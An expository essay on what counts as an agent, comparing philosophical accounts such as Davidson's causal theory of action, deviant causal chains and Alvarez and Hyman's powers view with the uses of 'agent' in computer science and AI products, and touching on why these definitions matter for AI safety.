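# What counts as an agent: intentional action, acting on the world, and the safety of AI systems

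## What do people mean by an agent?

An agent is something that acts, and agency is the capacity to act. Almost everyone would accept this, but people disagree about what it takes to act. Many philosophers reserve agency for beings that can act intentionally and for reasons, as adult humans do. Computer scientists usually apply the word "agent" more broadly, to any system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Chemists apply it more broadly still, to a substance that causes a reaction. In the last few years, technology companies have begun to use "AI agent" for a product in which an AI model uses tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, over many steps to carry out a task with limited supervision. Whether such a product is an agent depends on which of the older senses one has in mind, and one's view of its dangers may depend on that too.

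### Doing and happening

A man raises his arm to hail a taxi. Later a nurse lifts the same arm to look at his elbow, and that night a spasm jerks it upward while he lies in bed. The arm may follow the same path each time, but he acted only when he hailed the taxi. The other two movements happened to him. Ferrero starts from this contrast in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency* (2022), and adds that the man is still an agent during the spasm in the sense that he has the capacity to act, as he would be if he were unconscious. But he is not the agent of that movement. With respect to it he is a "patient", the philosophers' old word for whatever undergoes a change.

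Most events in the universe have no doer of this kind. A stone rolling downhill goes where gravity and the slope take it, and nobody explains its route by a goal. Gravity also moves a cyclist freewheeling down the same hill, but she watches the road and would brake or steer if the bicycle drifted towards the ditch. Ferrero counts this sort of coasting as an exercise of agency because the cyclist supervises what is going on and stands ready to correct it. If he is right, a person can act without making an effort.

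Ludwig Wittgenstein posed the best-known version of the question of what makes a movement an action. Whenever I raise my arm, my arm also goes up, and he asked what remains of the raising once we subtract the arm's upward movement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Descartes, Hobbes and Hume all gave roughly the same answer, that a desire or an act of will caused the movement. Many philosophers now say that the cause is an intention. Others reject the subtraction because it assumes that an action consists of a bodily movement plus something else.

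Ordinary language is not much help in deciding what counts as an agent. An earlier entry on action in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the verb "to do" is loose enough to cover coughing, sneezing and blinking, which are in some thin sense things people do. Ferrero treats sneezes, laughter at a clown and compulsive behaviour as borderline cases, which have only some of the features of things people plainly do.

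The distinction still matters in practice. Someone can dodge a flying ball by stepping out of its path, but a dog chasing them will change course. Someone chased by a human can also demand to know why, and can blame the pursuer if there is no good answer. It makes no sense to demand a justification from a dog or a ball.

### Five senses of the word

The encyclopedia entry on action begins with three layers: a fire is active when it burns a log, ants and cats act in a way that fire does not, and human beings do things intentionally, such as going to the shop or protesting against an injustice. Adding the computing use and reflection on one's own motives gives five senses of "agent", ordered from least to most demanding.

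1. In the *broad causal sense*, an agent is anything that brings about a change in something else. Acid is an agent when it dissolves metal.
2. In the *sense-and-act sense*, an agent is anything that takes input from an environment and acts on that environment. A thermostat reads the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off.
3. *Goal-directed agency* is behaviour that heads for an outcome and adjusts when something gets in the way, whether or not beliefs or intentions lie behind it. An ant on its way back to the nest walks round a puddle.
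4. *Intentional agency* is the capacity to act intentionally and for reasons, which philosophers usually explain by beliefs, desires and intentions. A woman reaches for a glass because she is thirsty and believes that it has water in it.
5. *Reflective agency* is intentional agency plus the capacity to assess and revise one's own aims and reasons. A smoker craves a cigarette, wishes that he did not, and sets about getting rid of the craving.

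The boundaries between the numbered categories are not always clear. A thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature even when someone opens a window, so it seems to adjust to an obstacle. A marble at the bottom of a bowl also rolls back whenever someone pushes it up the side, but few people would say that it is aiming at the bottom. Ferrero thinks that agency requires purposiveness, and that an account of purposiveness may need to exclude physical systems that merely settle into an equilibrium. He leaves open whether the pattern of outward behaviour is enough to make this distinction or whether the system must also contain some representation of its goal.

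The smoker example comes from a line of thought that Harry Frankfurt began in 1971. Frankfurt held that persons differ from other agents in caring about which of their desires move them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* explains. Other animals want things, but a person can also want to want something, or want to stop wanting it.

It would be natural to read the five senses as a ladder on which each rung contains the ones below. On some accounts it does not work that way. Consider a witness who deliberately stays silent. Many philosophers would say that she has exercised her agency, and yet she has not obviously changed anything, so she may be an intentional agent in this instance without being an agent in the broad causal sense. (One can reply that her silence does make a difference, because the inquiry stalls. Then the broad sense has to count absences as causes, which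 brings problems of its own.)

The biological accounts disrupt the order more seriously. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) proposed an account of "minimal agency" that requires an agent, among other things, to sustain itself through its own metabolism. Bacteria meet this requirement, but existing machines don't, however well they sense and act. Yet as Ferrero notes, a philosopher who explains agency by the causal role of beliefs and desires can allow that a machine with a rich enough psychology would be an agent, even without a metabolism. A machine could therefore satisfy the sophisticated account while failing the "minimal" one.

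Philosophers also disagree about how more complex kinds of agent relate to simpler ones. On an additive view, a more complex kind of agent has everything the simpler kind has, plus some further powers. On a transformative view, the new powers alter the old ones. A woman's thirst would then be a different sort of state from a dog's, since she can ask herself whether it gives her a good reason to drink, and the answer affects what she does. Anscombe is among those who deny that philosophers can build an account of intentional action out of simpler components. The dispute matters for machines because, if the additive view is correct, engineers who start from a sense-and-act system might reach intentional agency by adding the missing capacities one at a time, and a half-finished system would already have some of what matters. If the transformative view is correct, engineers can't assume either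 of these things.

A more demanding kind of agency also doesn't have to be a better one. Some readers of the Daoist classics find in them an ideal of action that goes beyond deliberation and purpose, and the reflective agent, who ranks highest on the European scale, would have to unlearn something to reach it.

### Intentional, reason, representation, environment

"Intentional" is the most confusing term in these definitions. Ferrero distinguishes a weak sense from a strong one. In the weak sense, it means little more than purposive, perhaps with the requirement that the creature has its goal in mind in some form, and many animals qualify. In the strong sense, an intentional agent understands its goals as goals, knows what it is doing, can plan, and is willing to give reasons and ask for them. Philosophers of mind also use the word in a technical sense, in which a mental state is intentional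 if it is about something. A belief about tomorrow's weather is intentional in that sense, even though nobody holds it on purpose.

In this literature, a reason is something that counts in favour of an action from the point of view of the one who acts. A mere cause, such as the pepper that makes someone sneeze, is not a reason in this sense. Ferrero allows that a dog may have reasons to chase someone, but the dog cannot be called on to justify the chase because it does not recognise them as reasons. Davidson became known for his work on whether the reason for which somebody acts must also be a cause of the action.

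A mental representation is an inner state with content, meaning that it presents things as being a certain way and can therefore be wrong. The woman's belief that there is water in the glass is false if the glass holds gin. The encyclopedia's entry on agency reports Kim Sterelny's point that where one researcher explains an animal's behaviour by a desire, another may explain it equally well by a drive, a simpler mechanism that does not need to represent anything. Two people can therefore agree about everything an animal visibly does and still disagree about whether it is an intentional agent.

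For an engineer, an environment is whatever a system takes input from and acts on. In *Intelligent agents*, a survey of the early research, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) count the physical world, a human user at a graphical interface, a collection of other agents and the internet as environments. Whether a system is an agent can depend on its environment. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) say that a robot whose only sensors are visual is not an agent in a place without light.

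Lawyers and economists also use "agent" for someone who acts for another person with that person's permission, as an estate agent does for a seller. Franklin and Graesser set this use aside because whoever acts for another must first be able to act. It is not discussed further here.

### Two literatures, one word

The loosest sense of "agent" is the oldest recorded in English. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, the Oxford English Dictionary's earliest example comes from a 1471 treatise on alchemy, in which an agent is "a force capable of acting on matter".

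The narrower philosophical idea has roots in Aristotle and Hume, but its present form comes from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) and Davidson's article "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). Anscombe and Davidson disagreed about a great deal, but both held that action in general should be explained in terms of intentional action. Anscombe's book does not use the word "agency" at all, and Davidson used it only occasionally, always assuming that agency is essentially intentional action. Philosophers adopted the word widely only later, partly because some of them had begun to resist that assumption.

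The word "agent" has a separate history in AI. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, traces it to a 1973 paper by Carl Hewitt and two colleagues, who described their basic unit of computation as "an active agent which plays a role on cue according to a script". That description does not require an agent to have beliefs or reasons. According to Wooldridge and Jennings, mainstream AI researchers gave agents little thought until the mid to late 1980s, after which interest grew fast. By 1995 Hewitt was remarking that agent researchers were embarrassed by the question of what an agent is, just as the rest of AI was embarrassed by the question of what intelligence is. Wooldridge and Jennings did not think the lack of a definition had to be a problem, but they warned that "agent" might become a "noise" term.

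The two literatures met in the work of Wooldridge and Jennings, who distinguished a weak notion of agency from a stronger one. On the weak notion, an agent is roughly a program that runs without direct intervention, communicates, responds to events and takes the initiative towards a goal. The stronger notion adds knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. For this they drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that it can be appropriate to treat a system as having beliefs and desires when this helps to predict what it will do. They thought of such terms as tools for describing complicated systems, so engineers acquired much of the vocabulary of intentional agency without having to settle whether their programs literally believed anything. The adjective "agentic" has a separate history. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) credits its popularity in academic writing to the psychologist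 Albert Bandura, who applied it to human beings.

### Why the mismatch matters now

When only specialists used the term "agent", each group could keep its own meaning. Companies now use it for products, and they also disagree about what it means. Bent compares two definitions from 2024, both built around large language models, the text-trained systems behind modern chatbots. The AI developer Anthropic defines an agent as a system in which such a model directs its own process and use of tools, and keeps control over how it accomplishes the task. The software company LangChain requires only that a model decide an application's control flow, meaning which step the program takes next. A help-desk program in which the model only sends each message to one of two queues would seem to meet LangChain's definition but not Anthropic's.

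*(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) reminds software engineers that philosophers mean something else by "agent", and confusing the two meanings can lead to two opposite mistakes. Suppose a purchasing program orders 400 chairs when the office needed 40. Someone who hears that "the agent decided to buy them" may start to think the program is at fault. On Ferrero's account, only agents with the full human set of capacities can bear duties and responsibilities, so unless the program has those capacities, the blame lies with the people who built it or put it to work. This worry is common enough that a symposium in Montreal was devoted to the gap between the two vocabularies, as Facal (2026) reports in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*. The opposite mistake is to conclude that a program without intentions cannot pursue anything and so needs no special watching, when it can still order the 400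 chairs.

Engineers have a practical problem whichever philosopher is right. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes a shift from models that keep no record between requests to systems that persist for hours or days and generate their behaviour while they run. Computer science has good methods for controlling programs whose behaviour is specified in advance, but its methods for these newer systems are much less mature. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), the typical actions are simple, such as fetching information from a website or clicking a button for a user, and none of them depends on a theory of intention.

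Readers can also misunderstand research findings if they assume a different definition of agency. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) presents experiments on how people assign causal responsibility when AI is involved. The experimenters state plainly that the only component of agency they varied was autonomy, roughly the system's freedom to set its own goals and means. A reader who skipped the definitions and assumed Anscombe's notion of agency would misunderstand what the results are about. Bent avoids this problem by using "agenticness" for the technical property and reserving "agency" for the philosophical concept.

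These definitions raise two questions. The first is whether they describe different things under one name or disagree about a single thing. The second is how a researcher's or legislator's choice of definition affects AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from AI systems. A definition that includes thermostats will hardly single out the dangerous systems. But if a definition requires reasons and reflection, it might exclude every AI system now in use, including some that can do a great deal of damage.

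## What is an action, on Davidson's account?

The American philosopher Donald Davidson developed the best-known account of intentional agency in a series of papers from 1963 onwards. *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001) collects most of them, and he admits in the introduction that later papers often forced him to rework earlier ones. Roughly, he holds that an event is an action if someone does it intentionally under at least one description, and that people do something intentionally when the right beliefs and desires cause it in the right way. He never managed to explain "in the right way" to his own satisfaction.

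### Acting for a reason

A woman is pulling up weeds. When a neighbour asks why, she says that she wants a beautiful lawn. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Davidson argues that a reason like hers has two parts. She has a *pro attitude*, his term for any state of wanting, valuing or feeling obliged, towards actions that improve her lawn, and she believes that pulling up weeds does this. Davidson calls the pair her *primary reason* and says that it "rationalizes" what she does, without implying that she is making excuses. People rarely mention both parts because one can usually be inferred from the other.

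Pro attitudes include moral principles, economic prejudices and passing whims. A person can have a pro attitude towards an action without judging it worth doing. Davidson's example is a man who has a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint and one day gives in to it, without ever thinking it a good idea.

A person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose two men both want to lose weight, believe that exercise would help, and exercise at the gym. One goes only for the company, and the other goes to lose weight. Davidson argues that the difference is that the wish and the belief cause only the second man's exercise. He concludes that the primary reason for an action is its cause.

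Many philosophers of the time, influenced by the later Wittgenstein, thought this was a mistake. They held that giving someone's reason means fitting what he did into a pattern that makes sense of it, and that this does not involve causes. A. I. Melden gave the example of a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. We understand the movement once we know that he is approaching the turn, that he ought to signal, and that drivers signal by raising an arm. Davidson accepts that this redescribes the movement and makes it intelligible. But a driver might know all of this and raise his arm only to wave to a friend. So fitting the movement into the pattern shows that he had a reason to signal, but not that he raised his arm for that reason.

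This is an argument by elimination. Davidson says that the causal account is the best one available until somebody offers a satisfactory alternative, so anyone who rejects it needs another explanation of the word "because". He does not prove that only causation could mark the difference, but most philosophers have since sided with him.

Much of the paper answers objections. One is that beliefs and desires are standing states, whereas causes are events. Davidson replies that people often name states as causes, as when they say a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect, and that there is usually an associated event, such as a driver noticing his turn coming up. Another objection is that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, and that wanting to turn on a light is too closely tied in meaning to turning it on. But a logical connection between two descriptions does not rule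 out a causal connection between the things they describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of sunburn, which is by definition the result of too much sun, but which the sun still causes.

Critics also objected that causation requires laws, and that no strict law connects wanting something with doing it. Davidson agrees that there is no such law, but denies that a desire needs one to cause an action. Suppose that a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's newspaper causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's. The event reported on page 5 caused the event reported on page 13, but nobody would look for a law about events reported on page 5. The law that connects them, if we knew it, would describe them in different terms. In the same way, a desire could cause an action even though the law connecting them mentions neither desires nor actions.

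### One event, several descriptions

Davidson also uses descriptions to explain what an action is. In his example, a man comes home and flips a switch, which turns on the light and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler that somebody is home. Davidson says that the man has done one thing, which can be described in four ways: he flipped the switch, turned on the light, illuminated the room and alerted the prowler.

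A reason explains this one thing only as described in a certain way. The man flipped the switch because he wanted to turn on the light. If flipping the switch and alerting the prowler are the same event, it might seem to follow that he alerted the prowler because he wanted to turn on the light, which is absurd. Davidson blocks the inference by tying each primary reason to a description. Take an action *A* and a description *d* of it. A pair of mental states is the primary reason for *A* under *d* only if it consists of

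- a pro attitude of the agent towards actions that have a certain property, and
- the agent's belief that *A*, as *d* describes it, has this property.

The man wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do so. He has no belief about alerting a prowler. His action is therefore intentional under the description "flipping the switch" and unintentional under "alerting the prowler".

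In "Agency" (1971), Davidson turns this into a criterion for action in general. A person is the agent of an event if what he does is intentional under at least one description. Alerting the prowler is the same event as flipping the switch, which the man did intentionally. So alerting the prowler is also something he did, though he did not mean to and does not know that he did.

If a woman tips out her cup on purpose, knowing that it holds coffee, she spills the coffee intentionally. If she thinks the cup holds tea, she does not spill the coffee intentionally, but spilling it is still her action because she meant to spill whatever was in the cup. If somebody jogs her hand, she can truthfully say "I spilled the coffee", but the spill is not her action because she was not doing anything intentionally in spilling it. The criterion also explains why mistakes are actions. A person can't misread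 a sign on purpose, though they can pretend to, but misreading a sign is still a way of reading it, and the person was reading intentionally.

It follows that there is a class of actions but no class of intentional actions. Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the arras but does not intentionally kill Polonius, although the two are the same man and there is only one killing. The killing is Hamlet's action under any description, but whether it is intentional depends on how one describes it.

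Davidson says that the one thing the man at the switch did was move his finger. Some actions have to be *primitive*, meaning that we do not do them by doing something else, and Davidson argues that these are bodily movements, in a broad sense of "movement" that includes standing still. (He would like to include mental acts such as deciding too, but he leaves them aside as difficult.) One might object that a person tying her shoelaces has no idea how her fingers move apart from the laces. Davidson replies that she knows she is moving her fingers in just the way that ties laces, and he thinks this description is enough, though it is uninformative.

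He then argues that primitive actions are the only actions there are. A queen moves her hand, which empties a vial of poison into the king's ear, and the king dies. If killing the king were a further act, caused by the movement of her hand, the queen would still have something to do after moving her hand. But she doesn't, because the poison will kill him without any further act of hers. So the killing is the movement of her hand, described by its result. "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature," Davidson writes, though he added in a 1979 note that the sentence is misleading out of context.

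On this account, if the king takes a day to die, the queen seems to have killed him a day before his death. Davidson knew of this puzzle and later replaced his first solution. Some philosophers avoid it by counting actions differently. For Alvin Goldman, the man at the switch performs four actions, one for each kind of act he exemplifies, and the intentional one "generates" the others. Others treat the smaller actions as parts of the larger one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers now widely agree that little else depends on how actions are counted. Goldman, for example, like Davidson, counts alerting the prowler as an action.

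### The accordion effect

When someone moves a finger, we can describe what he did by its nearest effect or by a much more distant one. The philosopher Joel Feinberg named this the *accordion effect*. Davidson thinks that only the description expands to include the results, whereas Feinberg wrote as if the action itself did.

On Davidson's account, a person is the agent of an effect only if it results from something he did intentionally. Davidson imagines a naval officer who presses a button to call a steward for a cup of tea, but the button fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*. The officer has sunk the *Bismarck*, because he pressed the button intentionally. If a wave had thrown him against the button, the ship would still have sunk, but he would not have been the agent of its sinking.

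Davidson concludes that the accordion effect applies only to agents, and that it can therefore serve as a mark of agency. If Jones swings a bat that hits a ball, and the ball breaks a window, we say that Jones broke the window, even though he is at the far end of the causal chain. We do not say that the bat broke the window, Davidson claims, although its movement also caused the breakage. He accepts that the ball broke the window, but he takes this as shorthand for saying that the ball's motion caused the breakage.

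Davidson responds to the broad causal sense of "agent" by treating acid that dissolves metal like a ball that breaks a window. An event involving the acid causes a change in the metal, but the acid performs no action that could be redescribed as dissolving it. Alvarez and Hyman's *Agents and their Actions* starts from a much wider description, on which an agent is something or someone that makes things happen.

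The evidence from ordinary speech seems weaker than Davidson makes it look. If an earthquake cracks a dam and the water sweeps away a village, a newspaper might report that the earthquake destroyed the village, attributing a distant result to something without intentions. Blaming the bat may sound wrong only because Jones is holding it. Davidson also notes limits on what we attribute to people. If Jones gets Smith to shoot Clifford, Jones has not shot Clifford, and we may hesitate to say that he killed him. Davidson does not rest much on the test, though. He says that it works only for some cases and does not help explain what makes a primitive action an action.

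One might reply that a person causes his own primitive actions, in a special sense in which the cause is the person and not an event. Davidson thinks this explains nothing. Suppose the causing is an event separate from the primitive action. Then either the person does it, and the original action was not primitive after all, or nobody does it, and the causing is more obscure than the action it was supposed to explain. If the causing is not a separate event, saying that he caused his action means only that he performed it. "Agency" ends without an account of action that does not rely on the idea of intention.

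### The conception and the theory

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the *standard conception* of action from the *standard theory*, which people often conflate under Davidson's name. On the standard conception, every action is either intentional under some description or derives from one that is, and acting intentionally is closely connected with acting for a reason. The standard theory adds that what makes an action intentional is being caused in the right way by mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions. Some philosophers accept the conception but not the theory because they think that reasons explain actions without causing them.

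Anscombe did much to establish the conception. She argued in *Intention* that one action can have many descriptions, and Davidson credits her with the point. But in 1963 he also named her among the writers who had urged philosophers to give up the causal view of reasons.

Anscombe and Davidson also differ over what agents know. Anscombe holds that we know what we are doing without observing ourselves or inferring it from evidence. Davidson agrees that an agent must know what he is doing under some description, but he thinks that someone can do a thing intentionally without knowing that he is doing it. For example, a man presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies, but he can't tell whether the bottom sheet is legible. If it is, he is making ten copies intentionally, although he knows only that he is trying to.

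A third difference between Anscombe and Davidson had narrowed by 1970. Both draw on Aristotle's practical syllogism, in which one premise gives the agent's goal and another a way to reach it. Anscombe treats the syllogism as reasoning someone might go through in judging that an action is worth doing, and she denies that it is deductive. For Davidson in 1963, it only laid out what it is to have a reason. Its conclusion followed deductively, but was merely that there was something to be said for the action. In his 1970 paper on weakness of will, Davidson gave up the claim that reasons and actions are deductively related. He came to think that if they were, nobody could make sense of a person who acts against his own best judgement.

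### Causes that go astray

In "Freedom to Act" (1973), Davidson uses the case of a climber against his own theory. The climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. This desire and belief so unnerve him that his grip loosens. His pro attitude and belief would rationalize letting go, and they cause his grip to loosen, yet he does not let go intentionally. On the usual reading, he does not act at all. Philosophers call this kind of causal route from attitudes to movement a *deviant causal chain*.

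The causal chain can also go astray outside the body. In an example of Daniel Bennett's, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The gunman acted, since he fired the gun on purpose, but it is less clear that he killed his enemy intentionally. David Armstrong suggested that the course of events has to match the agent's practical reasoning, and the usual repair today similarly requires it to match the agent's plan. The gunman planned to kill his enemy with a bullet, not a stampede. Davidson was not sure whether a repair of this kind would succeed. It seems to handle the gunman's case but not the climber's. The climber could let go without a plan for how his nerves and muscles would do it, so his attack of nerves doesn't depart from any plan.

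The same difficulty arises even if the climber intends to let go. In Davidson's telling, he never chose to loosen his hold, so a missing intention might seem to explain the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on agency gives a version in which he does intend to let go, and the intention unnerves him.

The notes to that entry list several attempts to deal with cases like the climber's:

- *Sensitivity.* Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop observe that in a normal action, a different intention would have led to a correspondingly different movement. If the climber had intended to let go with his left hand only, his nerves might still have loosened both. This seems to identify much of what is wrong. One can imagine a freakish nervous system, though, in which each alarming thought happens to produce the matching spasm, and it is hard to believe that such a person would be acting.
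- *Proximity.* Myles Brand and Alfred Mele require the mental state to be the immediate cause of what follows, with nothing in between. The attack of nerves comes in between, so the climber fails the test. But there are signals in the nerves and muscles between any intention and any movement of the hand. Brand and Mele need a principled way to treat these as part of acting and the trembling as an interruption.
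- *Content.* Markus Schlosser, who also wrote the encyclopedia entry, requires the movement to happen in virtue of what the mental state is about. It is, however, the content of the climber's thought that frightens him. Schlosser therefore has to distinguish between two ways in which content can make a difference, and he appeals to the dispositions at work in each.
- *Attention.* Wayne Wu holds that an intention works by directing attention, and that this connection breaks down in the deviant cases.

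None of these has become the standard solution. Goldman thought empirical science should determine what the right sort of causation is. Davidson took the theory to state only necessary conditions for acting, so finding the right mental causes does not prove that a creature or device acts. But if the theory is right about those conditions, showing that something has no beliefs or desires is enough to show that it does not act.

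### Intending without acting

In 1963 Davidson thought that intentions were nothing beyond reasons and actions. On this view, saying that James went to church with the intention of pleasing his mother only describes his going to church more fully. "Intending" (1978) begins with a case this view cannot explain, in which a man intends to build a squirrel house but never does anything about it. He has an intention, which must be a state of some kind, but there is no action to describe. Davidson thought the same state was probably present when people do act. For example, someone writing the *a* in "action" already intends to write the *c* next. He came to think that intending, which he had expected to explain easily in terms of the other notions, was the basic one.

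Some philosophers say that an intention to do something is a belief that one will do it. Davidson objects that reasons for intending to do something are different from reasons for believing that one will. A sailor who sees a squall coming intends to shorten sail so that the boat won't capsize. The danger of capsizing is a good reason to shorten sail, but it is not by itself evidence that he will.

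Davidson also distinguishes intentions from desires. A person can want to eat a sweet because it is sweet and want not to because it is poisonous. Davidson treats each desire as a judgement that an action is good *in so far as* it has some feature, and someone can consistently make many such judgements for and against the same action. An intention is what he calls an all-out judgement that an action of a certain kind is desirable, given everything the agent believes about the present and future. I may intend to eat something sweet without adding the condition "unless it is poisoned", because I assume that it won't be.

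Many later philosophers, including Michael Bratman, hold that intentions are distinct mental states that no combination of beliefs and desires can replace, and that we need them to plan ahead and guide what we do. This view fits easily with the causal theory, since intentions can be counted among the causes of action.

### Where is the agent?

David Velleman argued in 1992 that the standard theory has a fault even when the causes work normally. The earlier example of the smoker who wishes he did not crave cigarettes illustrates his objection. When the smoker lights a cigarette, his craving and his belief about how to satisfy it cause the movement in the usual way, so on the standard theory he acts for a reason. But he disowns the craving. Velleman thinks that a person could disown any of the ordinary attitudes that move him, and that these attitudes therefore don't "add up to the agent's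 being involved". He concludes that the theory at best covers defective actions and misses human action in the full sense.

Velleman still wanted to explain agency by mental causes. He looked for a mental state that nobody can disown and that could play the agent's role, and he settled on the desire to act in accordance with reasons. This desire fits because someone who asks whether there is good reason to follow it seems to be following it already. Bratman agrees that the standard theory does not explain how people govern themselves, but he appeals to policies about which of one's desires to treat as reasons, and he doesn't think these have to be impossible to disown. If the smoker has resolved not to treat his craving as a reason, the resolution counts as his own position because it helps keep his life coherent over time, even though he may one day revise it.

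Mele thinks the search is misguided. A desire can't deliberate or decide, as agents do, so it could be the agent only metaphorically. He also denies that the agent has gone missing. The smoker takes part in lighting the cigarette, though defectively, and Mele suggests that at most we have a *shrinking* agent. The standard theory was meant to explain what it is to do something intentionally, so its failure to explain autonomy or self-control is no objection to it. Philosophers can try to add accounts of those.

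Mele seems right about the smoker. If his wife complains that he has lit a cigarette, he can hardly answer that he had no part in it. Much of the disagreement arises because Velleman and Bratman want an account of reflective agency, in which people take a stand on their own motives, while Mele defends an account of intentional agency, in which people do things on purpose.

This does not settle some more radical objections. *Agency and Alienation* rejects the standard account altogether and recommends that we stop looking for an agent among the workings of the mind and recognise her place in the world she inhabits. Harry Frankfurt objects that the theory neglects how the agent guides a movement while it is under way. Melden argued much earlier that if desires cause our movements, we are helpless victims of whatever goes on inside us. Davidson replied that a cause does not always need somebody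 to do the causing. A person's own reasons can cause what he does without anyone pushing him, and on Davidson's view that is how an action comes to be free and intentional. Whether readers find this reassuring probably depends on whether they expected a further self behind the reasons.

### Thought, language and animals

In "Rational Animals" (1982), Davidson argues that belief, desire and intention all require language, and that a creature that cannot interpret anyone's speech has none of them. The philosopher Norman Malcolm had said that a dog chasing a cat thinks the cat has gone up an oak tree, but Davidson denies that this is literally true. Together with the standard conception, his argument implies that the dog does not act, and that human babies do not either.

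Davidson does not claim that each thought needs a sentence to express it. He starts from the idea that beliefs come in networks. To believe that the cat is up the tree, one has to believe a good deal about cats and trees, and these beliefs must largely fit together. Then he argues in two steps:

1. To have a belief, a creature must have the concept of belief.
2. To have the concept of belief, a creature must have language.

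Davidson uses surprise to argue for the first step. Suppose I believe there is a coin in my pocket, and I empty the pocket and find nothing. To be surprised, I have to do more than replace one belief with another. I have to notice the contrast between what I believed and what I now find, and so I have a belief that my earlier belief was false. Davidson contends that nobody could have a general stock of beliefs without being open to surprises of this kind.

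The second step concerns truth. To understand what a belief is, one must understand that it can be mistaken, which requires the idea of a world that does not depend on what anyone thinks. People who talk to each other have this idea, since they can disagree about the same thing. Davidson admits he does not know how to show that a creature couldn't get it in another way, so he offers an analogy. Someone bolted to the ground can tell in which direction an object lies but not how far away it is. To find the distance, he needs a second point of view, and Davidson suggests that language provides the line between two creatures' points of view.

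Against all this stands the plain fact that we explain what dogs do by their beliefs and desires, and that it works. Davidson accepts that it works. Someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles, he says, might explain a missile's path by saying that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane. This observer could be justified and would still be wrong, because the missile moves as it does on account of what its designers wanted and believed. In the case of animals we usually have no better explanation to put in place of the one by beliefs and desires, so Davidson would let us go on using it, as a pattern richer than the behaviour requires. (AI systems that produce language raise a different question from dogs and missiles.)

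Donald Weiss tried to show that a creature without language could reflect. He imagined Arthur, a "superdog" from another planet who has grown up alone. Arthur heats an unfamiliar metal, fails to hammer it into shape, sits motionless for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson agrees that if Arthur was surprised, he had beliefs, but objects that Weiss's description already assumes that he had them. The objection is fair, but it doesn't settle whether Arthur had beliefs, because Davidson has no independent proof that Arthur was merely startled.

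*Communication and Rational Responsiveness (2007)* identifies two controversial premises in the argument. The first is that a creature without the concept of objectivity has neither thought nor language. The second is that a creature can have this concept only if it is in linguistic communication with another, which Davidson could not prove. *Davidson's Master Argument* suggests that he may need only a thin, "deflationary" concept of belief, tied to a grasp of objective truth. That would make the first step less demanding, but he would still have to show that only language could supply the grasp of truth.

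So neither the standard conception nor the standard theory requires excluding animals. The exclusion depends on a further argument, which Davidson admits has a gap. Others credit animals with beliefs and desires wherever these best explain what the animals do. A philosopher could accept everything Davidson says about the light switch and still count the dog as an agent, provided she thinks a dog can believe there is a cat in the tree without having any idea of what a belief is.

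## Is anything that changes the world an agent?

Chemists correctly call acid an agent when it dissolves metal, although nobody thinks acid has beliefs. Wooldridge and Jennings (1994), in *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages*, quote a dictionary definition of an agent as "one who, or that which, exerts power or produces an effect". Sociologists and computer scientists also have broad definitions that don't mention beliefs or intentions, but these cover different things. Some sociologists count a speed bump as an actor, although it senses nothing. The definition in the best-known AI textbook fits a thermostat much better than a speed bump.

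### Acid, sunburn and curdled milk

Philosophers often introduce agency as the capacity to make things happen. Ferrero objects that this description is too broad because it includes mere happenings, such as the sun causing sunburn or vinegar curdling milk. He is willing to use it as a stand-in until philosophers work out something better.

Alvarez and Hyman count the sun and the vinegar as agents. They say that to make something happen is to exercise a power to cause an event of that kind. Oxygen has the power to rust iron and exercises it when iron rusts, so in their view oxygen is literally an agent. They think philosophers who disagree have mistaken one kind of agency for agency in general.

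Richard Taylor argued in 1966 that only self-moving beings (animals, humans and God) are agents, and that inanimate matter is always acted upon. Alvarez and Hyman reply that nothing is simply active or simply passive. A boxer, for example, is the agent of the punches he throws and the patient of those he receives. Inanimate things may seem passive if we think of sticks and stones, but less so if we think of radium or a volcano. Taylor also pointed out that it is never up to an acid whether it dissolves a lump of zinc. Alvarez and Hyman accept this, but they say it shows only that the acid can't choose whether to use its power. The man who dropped the zinc into the acid could choose whether to use his, and could do so for a reason. That makes him a special kind of agent, but the acid is still an agent.

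Alvarez and Hyman also disagree with Davidson about human action. Davidson argued that saying a person causes his own actions explains nothing. They agree that people do not cause their actions, but hold that people cause the *results* of their actions. When a man raises his arm, the result is that his arm rises, and his action is his causing it to rise. They deny that this causing is an event, which lets them avoid Davidson's puzzle about the queen who kills the king before he dies. If she poisons him in Elsinore on Tuesday and he dies in Horsholm on Thursday, then she killed him that week in Denmark, and there need not be a more exact answer about when and where. Their view also implies that omissions are not actions, so a witness who deliberately stays silent does something intentional but does not act.

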